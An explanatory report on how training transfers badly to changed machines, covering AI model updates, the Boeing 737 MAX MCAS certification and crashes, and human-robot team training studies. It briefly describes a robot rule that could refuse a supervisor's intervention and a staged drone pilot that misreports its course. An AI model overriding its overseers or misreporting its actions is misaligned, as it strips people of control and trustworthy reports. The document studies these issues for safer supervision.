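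In other cases, the drill was sound but pilots applied it too widely. Airline pilots repeatedly practise abandoning a take-off within a second when an engine fails at low enough speed. One expert estimated from memory that 90% of pilots also abandoned the take-off when a tyre burst. He considered this wrong because damaged tyres leave too little braking power to stop on the runway. The error is easy to understand because both events are sudden and happen at the same point in the take-off, and pilots had practised only one response.

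A simulator can also reward a bad technique. One expert learned to rescue a late landing in a heavy Boeing 737-900 by keeping the engine power on. He later discovered that if the real aircraft bounced with too much power on, it retracted the panels that hold it down and started flying again. The landing looked fine in the simulator, so an instructor who judged only the result would have had no reason to correct the technique.

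The medical expert described a drug that emergency teams must prepare from about 15 ampoules. In training, one person mixed a simple salt solution instead. When a team needed the real drug, that person could not prepare it in time without help. The hospital now practises the procedure only when it has expired stock of the drug, because the expert thought skipping the exercise was better than teaching it wrongly.

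The experts disagreed about whether trainees should ignore a warning so that they can practise what comes after it. To practise recovering from a stall, for example, pilots may have to ignore the first alarm, which they would normally respond to, and let the aircraft lose lift. Two experts thought a good explanation would prevent confusion, but three worried that pilots would learn to ignore stall warnings. Training supervisors on staged failures would raise the same problem, because trainees sometimes have to let a failure develop before they can practise handling it.

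Several of the ten experts interviewed said that people revert to old habits under stress, which is plausible but only an impression. All ten agreed that their organisations do not commonly measure the effects of training, partly because regulators require much of it anyway. The researchers chose the experts from their own professional network and took notes instead of recording the interviews. The interviews are therefore useful for identifying ways transfer can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

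Varying the exercises is a common remedy. Sawyer and colleagues found that practice under varied conditions helps skills transfer, and it might have helped the pilots in the tyre example. But Pennings and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which either too little or too much variety could lead to negative transfer.

### Pilots and gamers at the drone console

Pilots and video-game players are obvious candidates for operating drones, and each group brings different habits. The US Air Force introduced the Predator drone in the mid-1990s and for more than a decade trained only qualified pilots to fly it. Blitch (2012) reports in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, that it had begun to accept others by 2009. The Army had a related problem with ground robots, having fielded thousands with widely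 differing controls.

The theory of shared elements suggests that neither pilots nor gamers have an advantage in every part of flying a drone. Pilots already understand how speed, height and engine power affect one another, and they know the rules of the air. But they are used to feeling an aircraft move, a cue that a drone console does not provide. Gamers are used to steering through a screen, but may have learned to take risks because crashes in games do no harm. Which group learns faster could therefore depend on whether the test is a landing, a radio call or following a target. A fair comparison would train both groups to the same standard on the same drone and score emergencies separately.

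Flying skill carries over unevenly, even between crewed aircraft. Two of the experts Pennings and colleagues interviewed said some airlines are reluctant to hire former military pilots because military flying differs from operating an airliner. Two advised against training airline pilots in small aircraft because large ones handle differently. A drone console looks very different from a cockpit, so cockpit habits might be less likely to interfere.

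Blitch's own experiment tested a different kind of transfer, from flying with automation to flying without it. Twenty students learned basic manoeuvres on a Predator simulator in three blocks. They all flew by hand in the first and last blocks, but half of them had help from an autopilot in the middle block. All of them then had to land the drone, which they had never practised, and those who had used the autopilot did worse.

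This evidence is tentative because it comes from only 20 novices, but it agrees with earlier experiments in which people learned to run a simulated orange-juice plant. Some trainees had automation that came on by itself, and their performance fell when the experimenters removed it. Reducing the automation gradually did not prevent the fall. Supervisors who take over often have to do by hand what the machine normally does, so hours of operating a drone with its autopilot on may prepare them poorly for flying it when the autopilot fails.

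### Updates that break a mental model

A software update can change the situations in which a system is right without changing its controls, so the operator has to relearn when to intervene even though the system looks the same.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

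They measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

C = number of cases that both versions get right / number of cases that the old version got right.

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, while 0 means the new version fails every case the old one handled correctly. The score excludes old errors that the update fixes, because accuracy already reflects those fixes.

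To see how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game with Marvin, an AI assistant that judged whether objects were defective. Players earned four cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed for them, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

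After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced no new errors, players' scores improved. When it moved the errors to new places, players had to learn the new pattern, so they did worse than players whose Marvin had never changed.

A more accurate machine can lower earnings this much because of the payoffs. Over 100 objects, a player who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts the 80 correct judgments and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 errors of the updated Marvin fall among the objects that this player trusts, so the player accepts 65 correct judgments and 15 wrong ones and earns only $0.20. A careless player who accepts every judgment earns nothing before the update and $1.00 after it. The update therefore hurts the player who knew the machine best, even though its compatibility score of 65/80, or about 0.81, might look acceptable.

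The game is simpler than most supervision of autonomous systems. Players found out after every object whether they had been right, so they could relearn Marvin's errors fairly quickly. An operator who seldom gets such feedback could keep an outdated mental model for much longer.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training methods produce compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on 5,000 examples ranked cases by risk more accurately, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76, meaning they got 24% to 60% of the old models' correct answers wrong. Some of these errors may come from a change in the cutoff between yes and no, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

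Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

total penalty = L + λ × D,

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much D counts. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that further gains became more costly.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their training method reduced the number of newly wrong answers by up to 40% in one update. They also argue that an update should preserve the old version's behaviour even where both versions are wrong, because users may have learned to work around familiar mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for supervised systems. A crew that knows its radar mislabels one type of aircraft can look out for that error,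 but not if an update shifts it to another type. But this would be a poor reason to leave a dangerous fault unrepaired, and a developer who repairs one can tell the crew what has changed.

Changes in a machine-learning system are often hard to explain. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts cannot say why two versions give different answers to the same input. An explanation of the current version does not show what changed, and a summary of the update may be too general to help with a particular decision. Compatibility scores also have limits because they require known correct answers, and doctors have no agreed test to provide these for some conditions, such as sepsis.

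Hatherley also describes how copies of one system can diverge if two hospitals update them separately on their own data. A doctor who moves between the hospitals would then find the same interface but different behaviour. Military operators could face the same problem if units retrained their systems for local conditions, even though they would still be formally qualified on the same machine.

Recent language models still lose some abilities when developers update them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of several fairly small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. The new failures were not simply the problems on which the old version had been least confident, so a new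 version could fail even problems that the old one had solved confidently.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new version or a large shift in its answers. Some helped on particular tasks, but none worked best for every task and update. They showed that a system could send risky cases back to the old version. Falling back this way might suit a service that answers questions, but in a weapon or vehicle, switching between versions could make it even harder for the operator to predict what the machine will do.

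Showing operators where an update has changed the machine's behaviour seems more promising than just announcing the update. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. After each correction, the agent switched to a new version, which could be better or worse. Some participants compared the two versions on the board they had just corrected, while others saw them on a board where the versions' scores differed most.

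When an update was harmful overall, the group that saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the familiar board. Both groups had been told that updates could make the agent worse, so a general warning was not enough. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, and participants felt it showed the effect of their corrections more clearly.

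The participants were not professional operators, and the grid was far simpler than any real system. The researchers could also use a scoring rule to find situations where the versions differed. Testers of a real machine would have to find those situations themselves, and they could not show operators a new failure that had not appeared in any of their test scenarios.

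## The Boeing 737 MAX and training for differences between aircraft

Civil aviation has the most developed method for deciding how far a qualification carries over to a similar machine. Airlines often move pilots between versions of the same aircraft, and a full course for each version would mostly repeat what the pilots already know. Regulators therefore rate the differences between versions and base the extra training on those ratings. Under this method, experienced Boeing 737 pilots could move to a new version, the 737 MAX, without a simulator session. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Before both crashes, an automatic function that the training did not cover repeatedly pushed the nose down.

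### Type ratings and difference levels

A pilot needs a type rating to command a large aircraft or any jet in the United States. The rating is a permanent entry on the pilot's certificate for that type of aircraft. It is broader than a nuclear operator's licence, which covers a particular plant. A single 737 rating covers every version from the first, certified in 1967, to the MAX, but a pilot may still need differences training before flying another version.

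The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, convenes a Flight Standardization Board of its own staff to decide how much training pilots need for the differences between two aircraft. The Board rates each relevant difference from A to E, and the highest rating sets the minimum training for that pair. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the current method. It took effect on 11 September 2025 and replaced a 2013 edition, which the Board used to assess the MAX.

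| Level | Minimum training | When it is enough | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual page | The difference is obvious once pointed out, or harmless if forgotten | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | The systems work alike, but pilots must understand the difference | Oral or written test |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a particular system | Pilots need hands-on skill with that system | Check on such a device |
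| D | Practice on a device that reproduces flight in real time | Pilots must combine several skills | Check of the differences in simulated flight |
| E | A high-fidelity simulator or the aircraft itself | The differences are large, usually in handling | Usually a full proficiency check |

Versions that differ by no more than Level D share a type rating. Level E differences normally lead to a separate rating, although the FAA allows exceptions for equipment such as head-up displays. Moving from the old version to the new one may also require a higher level of training than moving back.

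The boundary between Levels B and C matters most for the MAX. Pilots have to practise from Level C upwards, but at Level B they can qualify without touching a control, on the assumption that a pilot who understands a difference will also act correctly when necessary.

### The six tests

The manufacturer starts the process by choosing a familiar base aircraft, listing how the new one differs, and proposing levels and a test plan. It agrees with the Board in advance on how to interpret the possible results. The Board then runs whichever of its six tests it needs.

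T1 checks whether two aircraft are practically equivalent. Pilots who regularly fly the base aircraft take a flight check in it, then one in the new aircraft without training for it. If they pass, the Board assigns Level A or B. T2 compares how the two aircraft handle. Pilots fly selected manoeuvres in both, again without training for the new one. If they fail, the Board assigns Level E and a separate type rating.

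If they pass T2, the Board uses T3 to test the manufacturer's differences course. Pilots complete the course and take a flight check. They then fly realistic routes, with ordinary weather and air traffic control, so that the Board can see the effects of faults and of mistakes related to the differences. T4 examines how often pilots need to refresh their skills. T5 evaluates a complete course for a new type, or for an aircraft that has failed T2 or T3. T6 checks whether take-offs and landings in one aircraft count towards the recent experience pilots need in another.

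T1 and T2 show what pilots do at the first attempt, which a count of training hours saved does not. But the tests make the pilot's job easier than it would be in an emergency, because a safety pilot from the manufacturer sits alongside and can take over routine monitoring, set up systems and manage the checklists.

### How the 737-8 qualified for Level B

The 737-8 was the first version of the MAX. In July and August 2016, the Board ran T2 and T3 to compare it with the previous-generation 737-800. In March 2017, the month the FAA certified the aircraft, the Board ran T5 on the full course for new 737 pilots. In September it ran T3 in the opposite direction, from the 737-8 to the 737-800, and T1 on the 737-9, another version of the MAX. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) lists these tests and records that the Board found the courses suitable. For a pilot moving from the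 previous generation to the MAX, the required level was B.

The requirements did not cover the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's larger engines made its nose tend to rise too readily in some steep or slow manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft nose-up or nose-down. Pilots call this adjustment trim. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

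MCAS was hard to detect in a handling comparison because, when it worked, it helped the MAX handle like its predecessor, which is what T2 tests for. The Board repeated T2 with revised flight-control software in March 2019, after the first crash, and confirmed its 2016 result. The two aircraft may well have handled alike in the manoeuvres the pilots flew, but that result did not show what would happen if MCAS acted on a false reading.

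Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013, long before the crashes, but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on an inquiry by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The inspector general, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, explains that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the speed trim system, an automatic trim function on the previous model.

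Boeing later gave MCAS considerably more power to lower the nose but did not send certification documents on the change to the FAA. AIN (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that the Board staff who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general they did not.

A later inspector general's review, summarised by HSToday, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process's limitations had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The leading Republicans on the House Transportation Committee and its aviation subcommittee drew a similar conclusion from the first inquiry, saying in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process but that some of the underlying assumptions needed to be re-evaluated. If that is right, stricter compliance with the old rules alone would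 not have revealed the problem.

### The commercial value of avoiding the simulator

Boeing wanted Level B from early in the programme. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, describes Level B as a design objective and traces its implications for MCAS. Without a simulator requirement, the jet was cheaper for airlines to introduce and easier for Boeing to sell, as the committee also says in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing's 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

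A manufacturer in this position has a reason to present every new feature as a small change to an old one. The Board may ask whether pilots need to practise with MCAS if the manufacturer calls it a new flight-control function. Calling it an extension of the speed trim system makes it appear to fit Level B, in which the systems work alike and pilots only need to understand what has changed.

The House investigators found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS from pilot documents and, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes, accused it of concealing the software from pilots. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, but the inspector general, who was independent of both parties, also found that Boeing had not sent the FAA the documents on the stronger MCAS. The pressure could have affected the result just by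 influencing what Boeing told the Board. None of this shows that the Board's members lowered their standards to please Boeing.

### What pilots saw when MCAS misfired

The day before the first crash, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to one of its MAX aircraft. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them what to do. They switched off electric power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches, then trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

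The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches. The next morning, 29 October 2018, a new crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots kept countering it but eventually lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of sensor failure triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

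To stop MCAS, the pilots had to notice that the stabiliser was moving when it should not, and recognise this as the problem to deal with first. They then had to bring the nose back up with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, shut off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. The order mattered because the hand wheel is harder to turn when the aircraft is flying faster or the stabiliser is further out of position.

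Experience on older 737s made the first of these steps harder. On those aircraft, the speed trim system also moves the stabiliser without a command from the pilots, so they learn that some automatic movement is normal. They had trained for a runaway stabiliser that kept moving, but MCAS moved it in bursts, stopped when the pilots trimmed against it, and started again a few seconds later. The same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of an imminent stall, and messages about unreliable speed and altitude. Those warnings suggested other problems, which had their own checklists.

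On the previous generation of the 737, pulling back on the control column stops automatic nose-down trim, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. Pilots who pulled back and felt the trouble continue had reason to think that something other than the trim was at fault. This is the most dangerous condition for negative transfer, because the cockpit felt the same but a natural action no longer worked. The habit is a plausible part of the explanation, but no one has shown experimentally that it delayed either crew.

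### Should the crews have coped?

Those who hold the pilots largely responsible can point out that the right procedure already existed. Every 737 pilot was supposed to know how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, and the cutout switches work whatever the cause, so a crew did not need to have heard of MCAS to use them. The earlier Lion Air flight showed that the procedure could save the aircraft. The crew of flight 610 also kept control through many activations of MCAS, which gave them minutes to use the switches.

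A shortage of ordinary 737 experience is not a convincing explanation for either crash. The House investigators noted that both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,200 hours on 737s and that the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, including 103 on the MAX. Still, there were reasons to doubt the airlines and some of their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record and a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. The Ethiopian first officer had held a commercial licence for only three months.

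Boeing's own tests produced evidence against its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing learned during development that pilots might not diagnose the malfunction quickly, but changed neither the design nor the training. After the crashes, Boeing acknowledged that it had expected faster responses than pilots had demonstrated.

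Of the three crews who faced the fault in these accounts, only one recovered, with the help of a third pilot who was free to watch while the others flew. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to trim it adequately by hand. They had also left the engines at high power, which made the problem worse. They appear to have then turned the electric trim back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. They knew at least part of the procedure, but that was not enough once the stabiliser was badly out of position.

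Both views can be partly right. Some crews could have saved these aircraft, and better flying might have saved the Ethiopian one. But if an aircraft's safety depends on pilots acting promptly, almost every crew must succeed, including tired crews and those with a new first officer. Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard without telling them what they were guarding against. Boeing's assumption about how they would respond therefore seems a more important failure than the crews' mistakes.

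### Simulator training since 2020

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would not activate repeatedly, and changed other parts of the flight-control software. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA made simulator training a condition for flying it. Each pilot must make MCAS activate during an approach to a stall, see it trim the nose down, and see it trim back up during the recovery. Each pilot must also handle a runaway stabiliser that requires manual trim, and use manual trim during an approach, while levelling off and during an abandoned landing.

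In another exercise, a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off makes the speed display unreliable. The two crews faced a similar situation, but the exercise uses the repaired software. One pilot of each pair has to fly with the fault, including during an abandoned landing. Another exercise demonstrates a new monitor that compares the flight-control computers' trim commands. Classroom work covers MCAS and seven related checklists, and in other exercises pilots learn to set priorities when one fault sets off several alarms.

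Pilots of both the MAX and the previous generation of the 737 must now practise handling a runaway stabiliser, trimming manually and flying with unreliable airspeed at least every three years. They can do the recurrent airspeed training in a simulator for either generation. This weakens the claim that the existing procedure was enough, because the FAA evidently thought pilots needed more practice with it even on aircraft without MCAS.

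The change fit awkwardly into the rating system. In the 2020 differences table, the MCAS entry still shows no change in flight characteristics or procedures and a training level of B. The simulator requirement is in a separate appendix, which the summary table marks with "(E*)" beside the ordinary rating of B. A 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* gives the training level as just E*. MAX pilots still hold the same type rating as other 737 pilots, and after the initial simulator training, Level B training is enough to stay current on the differences.

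The Board has continued to assess new variants. In January 2021 it judged by analysis alone that the 737-8200 was equivalent to the 737-8. In May 2021 it ran T1 on the smaller 737-7, and in May and June 2026 it tested the handling of the larger 737-10. The draft adds training for the 737-10's landing gear and for a system called Enhanced Angle of Attack, both at Level A.

The Board assessed the Enhanced Angle of Attack system in Boeing's fixed-base simulator but did not evaluate how pilots would manage when moving from an aircraft with the system to one without it. For aircraft without it, the draft refers pilots to the existing MAX training. That may be sufficient, since the main difference is which checklists apply, and pilots read those as they go. But an airline may operate both kinds of aircraft, and pilots who have come to rely on the system could find it harder to fly without it.

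### When the assessors do not know what to test

The Board's method is good at assessing differences that someone has listed. It can show that a new display confuses pilots, that an aircraft lands differently, or that a computer lesson leaves pilots unable to operate a system. It also requires experienced pilots to demonstrate their skill in the new aircraft, which is better evidence than their hours in the old one. But the Board rated the training without knowing how strong MCAS had become, so it had little reason to test what happened when MCAS failed.

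Congress responded with a law in December 2020, and the current guidance reflects it. Manufacturers should tell the Board about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it fails and how it alerts pilots. They should also disclose any failure they have classed as less severe because they expect pilots to step in. For larger passenger aircraft, they must justify their assumptions about how pilots are likely to respond and how long pilots have before the effects get worse. The guidance is not itself legally binding, though parts of it rest on legal duties to disclose safety-critical information.

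These rules would probably have brought MCAS to the Board's attention. They help less when a manufacturer discloses a system but misjudges how pilots will respond. Outside checks on that judgment have also had problems. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

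The law now also requires airline pilots with varying levels of experience to fly the tests, as Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* explains. The Board had generally used FAA inspectors, according to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the agency on airline training. For the 737-10, the Board used six pilots licensed in the United States, Canada and Ireland and two from the FAA, with between 2,600 and 35,000 hours of experience. It has no record of how experienced the pilots who tested earlier 737s were, so nobody can use its files to check how typical the 2016 pilots were.

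Even the new group included nobody as inexperienced as the Ethiopian first officer, and eight people are too few to establish that almost every crew would cope. If one pilot in ten would mishandle a particular failure, the chance that all eight handle it correctly is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The test would therefore miss the problem more than four times in ten, even if all eight pilots faced that failure.

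Comparing each version of an aircraft only with the one before can also hide how much has changed across the whole series. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. The Board has never evaluated a direct move from the oldest 737s to the MAX, even though both fall under the same type rating. The current guidance is for assessors to choose a base aircraft that lets them consider the accumulated changes as well as the latest ones.

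Assessors could also look for differences that nobody has listed by making each important sensor fail in a simulator that runs the final software, without telling the pilots what to expect. T3 already includes realistic flights with faults. If one of those flights in 2016 had included a false angle-of-attack reading and the final version of MCAS, the Board would probably have seen the nose go down and asked why.

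## Experiments in training people and machines together

The required training for the 737 MAX covered only differences that someone had listed. In joint training, operators practise with the machine itself, so they may also come across behaviour that nobody thought to list.

Most of the experiments borrow a method used to train human teams. In procedural training, a team repeats one routine until it is fluent. In cross-training, team members swap roles to learn what the others expect. In perturbation training, instructors disturb the task so that the team has to find new ways to coordinate.

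### Swapping roles with a robot

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried role-swapping on a simple factory task at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Human-robot cross-training*. A person places screws in three positions and an industrial robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before the robot starts drilling, while others want each screw drilled as soon as it is in place. A robot tuned to one worker's habits may therefore work poorly with another.

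The robot's software treats the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices whose results are partly random. A state s describes which screws are in place and which the robot has drilled. In each state the robot can take an action a, such as drilling a screw or waiting. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the task then moves to state s′. The only randomness in this task comes from the person, so T is in effect a prediction of what the person will do. The reward R(s, a) measures how desirable the action is. From T and R, the software calculates a policy, which gives the robot's best action in each state.

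Training takes place in a virtual workshop and repeats three steps:

1. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the virtual robot drills according to its current policy. The software records what the person did in each state and updates T.
2. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person now does the drilling, and the software places the screws by drawing actions at random from T. Whenever the person takes action a in state s, the software adds a fixed amount r to R(s, a).
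3. The software calculates a new policy from the updated T and R.

The first step is mostly counting. Suppose that the person has three possible placements at some point, and the designer starts the software off as if it had already seen each of them once. Each then has a probability of one third. If the person chooses the left position seven times in a row, the counts become 8, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits:

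H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of action i. In this example it falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92. A designer with more confidence in the starting model would begin with larger counts, and the robot would adapt more slowly. With starting counts of ten each, the same seven choices would raise the probability of the left position only to 0.46.

The rotation phase changes what the robot does. Suppose, ignoring later steps, that waiting starts with a reward of 5, drilling starts with a reward of 3, and r is 4. After the person drills once in that state, drilling is worth 7 and the robot stops waiting. If r were only 1, the person would have to drill three times before the robot changed its behaviour.

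Low entropy means only that a person is predictable, and someone who makes the same mistake every time is predictable too. Nikolaidis and Shah found that entropy after training differed between participants who kept to one way of working and those who switched, so they suggested using it to detect changes in behaviour or operator errors. This would reverse the supervisor's role, because the machine would be checking the person. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) returns to the idea.

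### Results of the cross-training experiment

Thirty-six people recruited at MIT took part. The experimenters first asked how each person preferred to do the task, then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that preference. One group cross-trained. The other always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a common way to train software by reinforcement learning. Both groups then did the task with the real robot, Abbie.

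| Average result | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

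All these differences were statistically significant. The times cover only the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while the robot was drilling, because people with other preferences would have waited anyway. Simultaneous movement was 71% longer after cross-training. The paper also reports that human waiting time fell by 41%, but the averages give a fall of 29%. The 41% is how much longer the comparison group waited than the cross-trained group.

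Teams that cross-trained worked together more smoothly, but the experiment cannot show how much the people had learned about the robot, because the two groups' robots learned by different methods. In cross-training, the person showed the robot exactly what they wanted by doing the drilling themselves. In the other group, the person rated the robot's actions, and a bad rating only ruled out one action. Nikolaidis and Shah attribute some of the waiting in the experiment to robots that had not learned the person's preference. A third group that worked from the start with a robot that already had the right policy would have helped separate the robot's learning from the human's.

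Higher trust was reasonable here, because the cross-trained robots nearly always did what their partners wanted. But nobody tested what the participants would do if the robot went wrong. Nikolaidis and Shah also cite research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less alike. Similar models help people coordinate, but a supervisor needs an accurate model. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado agreed with the computer's incorrect classification of it.

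Cross-training also requires roles that a person can take over and that are few enough to learn. The drilling task had only 27 states. An air defence operator cannot take the place of an interceptor, but could classify tracks from the data the computer receives. That might teach the operator where the computer's labels come from, although these experiments did not test this.

### Practising with disturbances

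Perturbation training avoids this difficulty because everyone keeps their own role. For instance, an instructor might block the usual route for passing on a piece of information so that the team has to find another. *Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared this method with the other two. Twenty-six human teams each flew nine missions with a simulated drone, three of which tested how they handled new situations. Perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in one test and gained the most shared knowledge of teamwork. Procedurally trained teams adapted least well, which fits the Army board's criticism of rote drills in Patriot training.

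Long practice together may not have the same benefit. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports that mixed teams, whose members had not worked together for long, adapted better to disturbances. If this also holds for people and machines, a crew that spends months with one well-behaved system could become very fluent with it but less able to adapt to disturbances. Both studies concern human teammates, so they can only suggest what might happen with a machine.

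Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, applied the method to a simulated emergency. A person and a robot had to put out five house fires, with ten seconds to agree on each move. Wind spread the fires, and dry conditions made houses burn out sooner. Thirty-six people trained in one of three ways, each for six rounds. One group had the same calm conditions in every round. The other two practised calm, windy and dry conditions twice each. In one of these two groups, the robot continually revised a single set of lessons. In the other, the robot used a method called AdaPT to store what it had learned about each condition separately and draw on this library when conditions changed.

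The teams then faced three tests: calm weather with a new pattern of fires, very dry weather with some wind, and strong wind with some dryness. Teams with AdaPT robots did significantly better than the procedurally trained teams in the very dry test. They also did better on average in strong wind, but that difference was not significant. In calm weather, the two groups did about equally well, even though the procedural group had practised only in calm weather. In two of the three tests, AdaPT teams also beat teams that had practised the same disturbances with the other kind of robot.

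Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that people could not make up for a robot that learned poorly. That conclusion is sound, but it makes the benefit to the people hard to isolate, because the AdaPT group differed from the procedural group in both its practice and its robot. Comparing the procedural group with the group that practised disturbances with the ordinary robot would show what people learned from the disturbances, but the researchers tested each of these groups only against the AdaPT group. The robots also ran 200,000 simulated iterations before each round of training with a person, so they did most of their practice alone.

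Another 12 people trained with AdaPT in the simulation and then took the tests with a real robot. They did slightly better than those who stayed in the simulation, but the difference was not significant. This is encouraging for training that has to start in a simulator.

The robot's rule for handling human suggestions fits a partnership better than it fits supervision. It rejected a suggestion if

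Q(h, r*) − Q(h, r) > ε,

where h is the person's own next action, r is the action the person suggests for the robot, and r* is the action the robot's software rates highest. Q is the software's estimate of how well the task will go, and ε is how much worse a suggestion may look before the robot refuses it. When the researchers replaced the human with software that acted at random, giving the robot more say did at least as well in eight of ten simulated tasks. But the rule depends on the robot's estimates being right. A supervisor usually steps in because those estimates look wrong, and a robot that used them to judge the intervention could refuse it.

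### Teams whose machine fails

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that is more relevant to intervention because the machine partner repeatedly failed. In each of 30 teams, two participants worked as navigator and photographer for a simulated drone. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. This let the experimenters stage failures that would be hard to produce on demand with real software.

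All teams had slides and a 40-minute practice mission, but the training differed between three groups of ten teams. In coordination training, the pilot asked for missing information, or sent its own, after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, to get the humans into the habit of sharing information early. In calibration training, the slides warned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice it was slow to reply, and a researcher told the participants to resend their message. The third group had ordinary training.

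The teams then flew five missions with the standard pilot. In some, equipment failed, for example when a screen lost its flight data. In others, the pilot kept asking for information it had already received, or flew at the wrong speed and height for the target. In a simulated cyberattack, it headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Teams had seven minutes to overcome each equipment or pilot failure and ten to overcome the attack.

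Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Instead, coordination training made teams more likely than the ordinary group to overcome the pilot's failures (p = 0.024), but made no difference with equipment failures. Calibration training did not measurably improve performance. After the fifth mission, participants who had received calibration training agreed more strongly than either other group that they trusted the pilot, but a longer trust questionnaire showed no significant difference.

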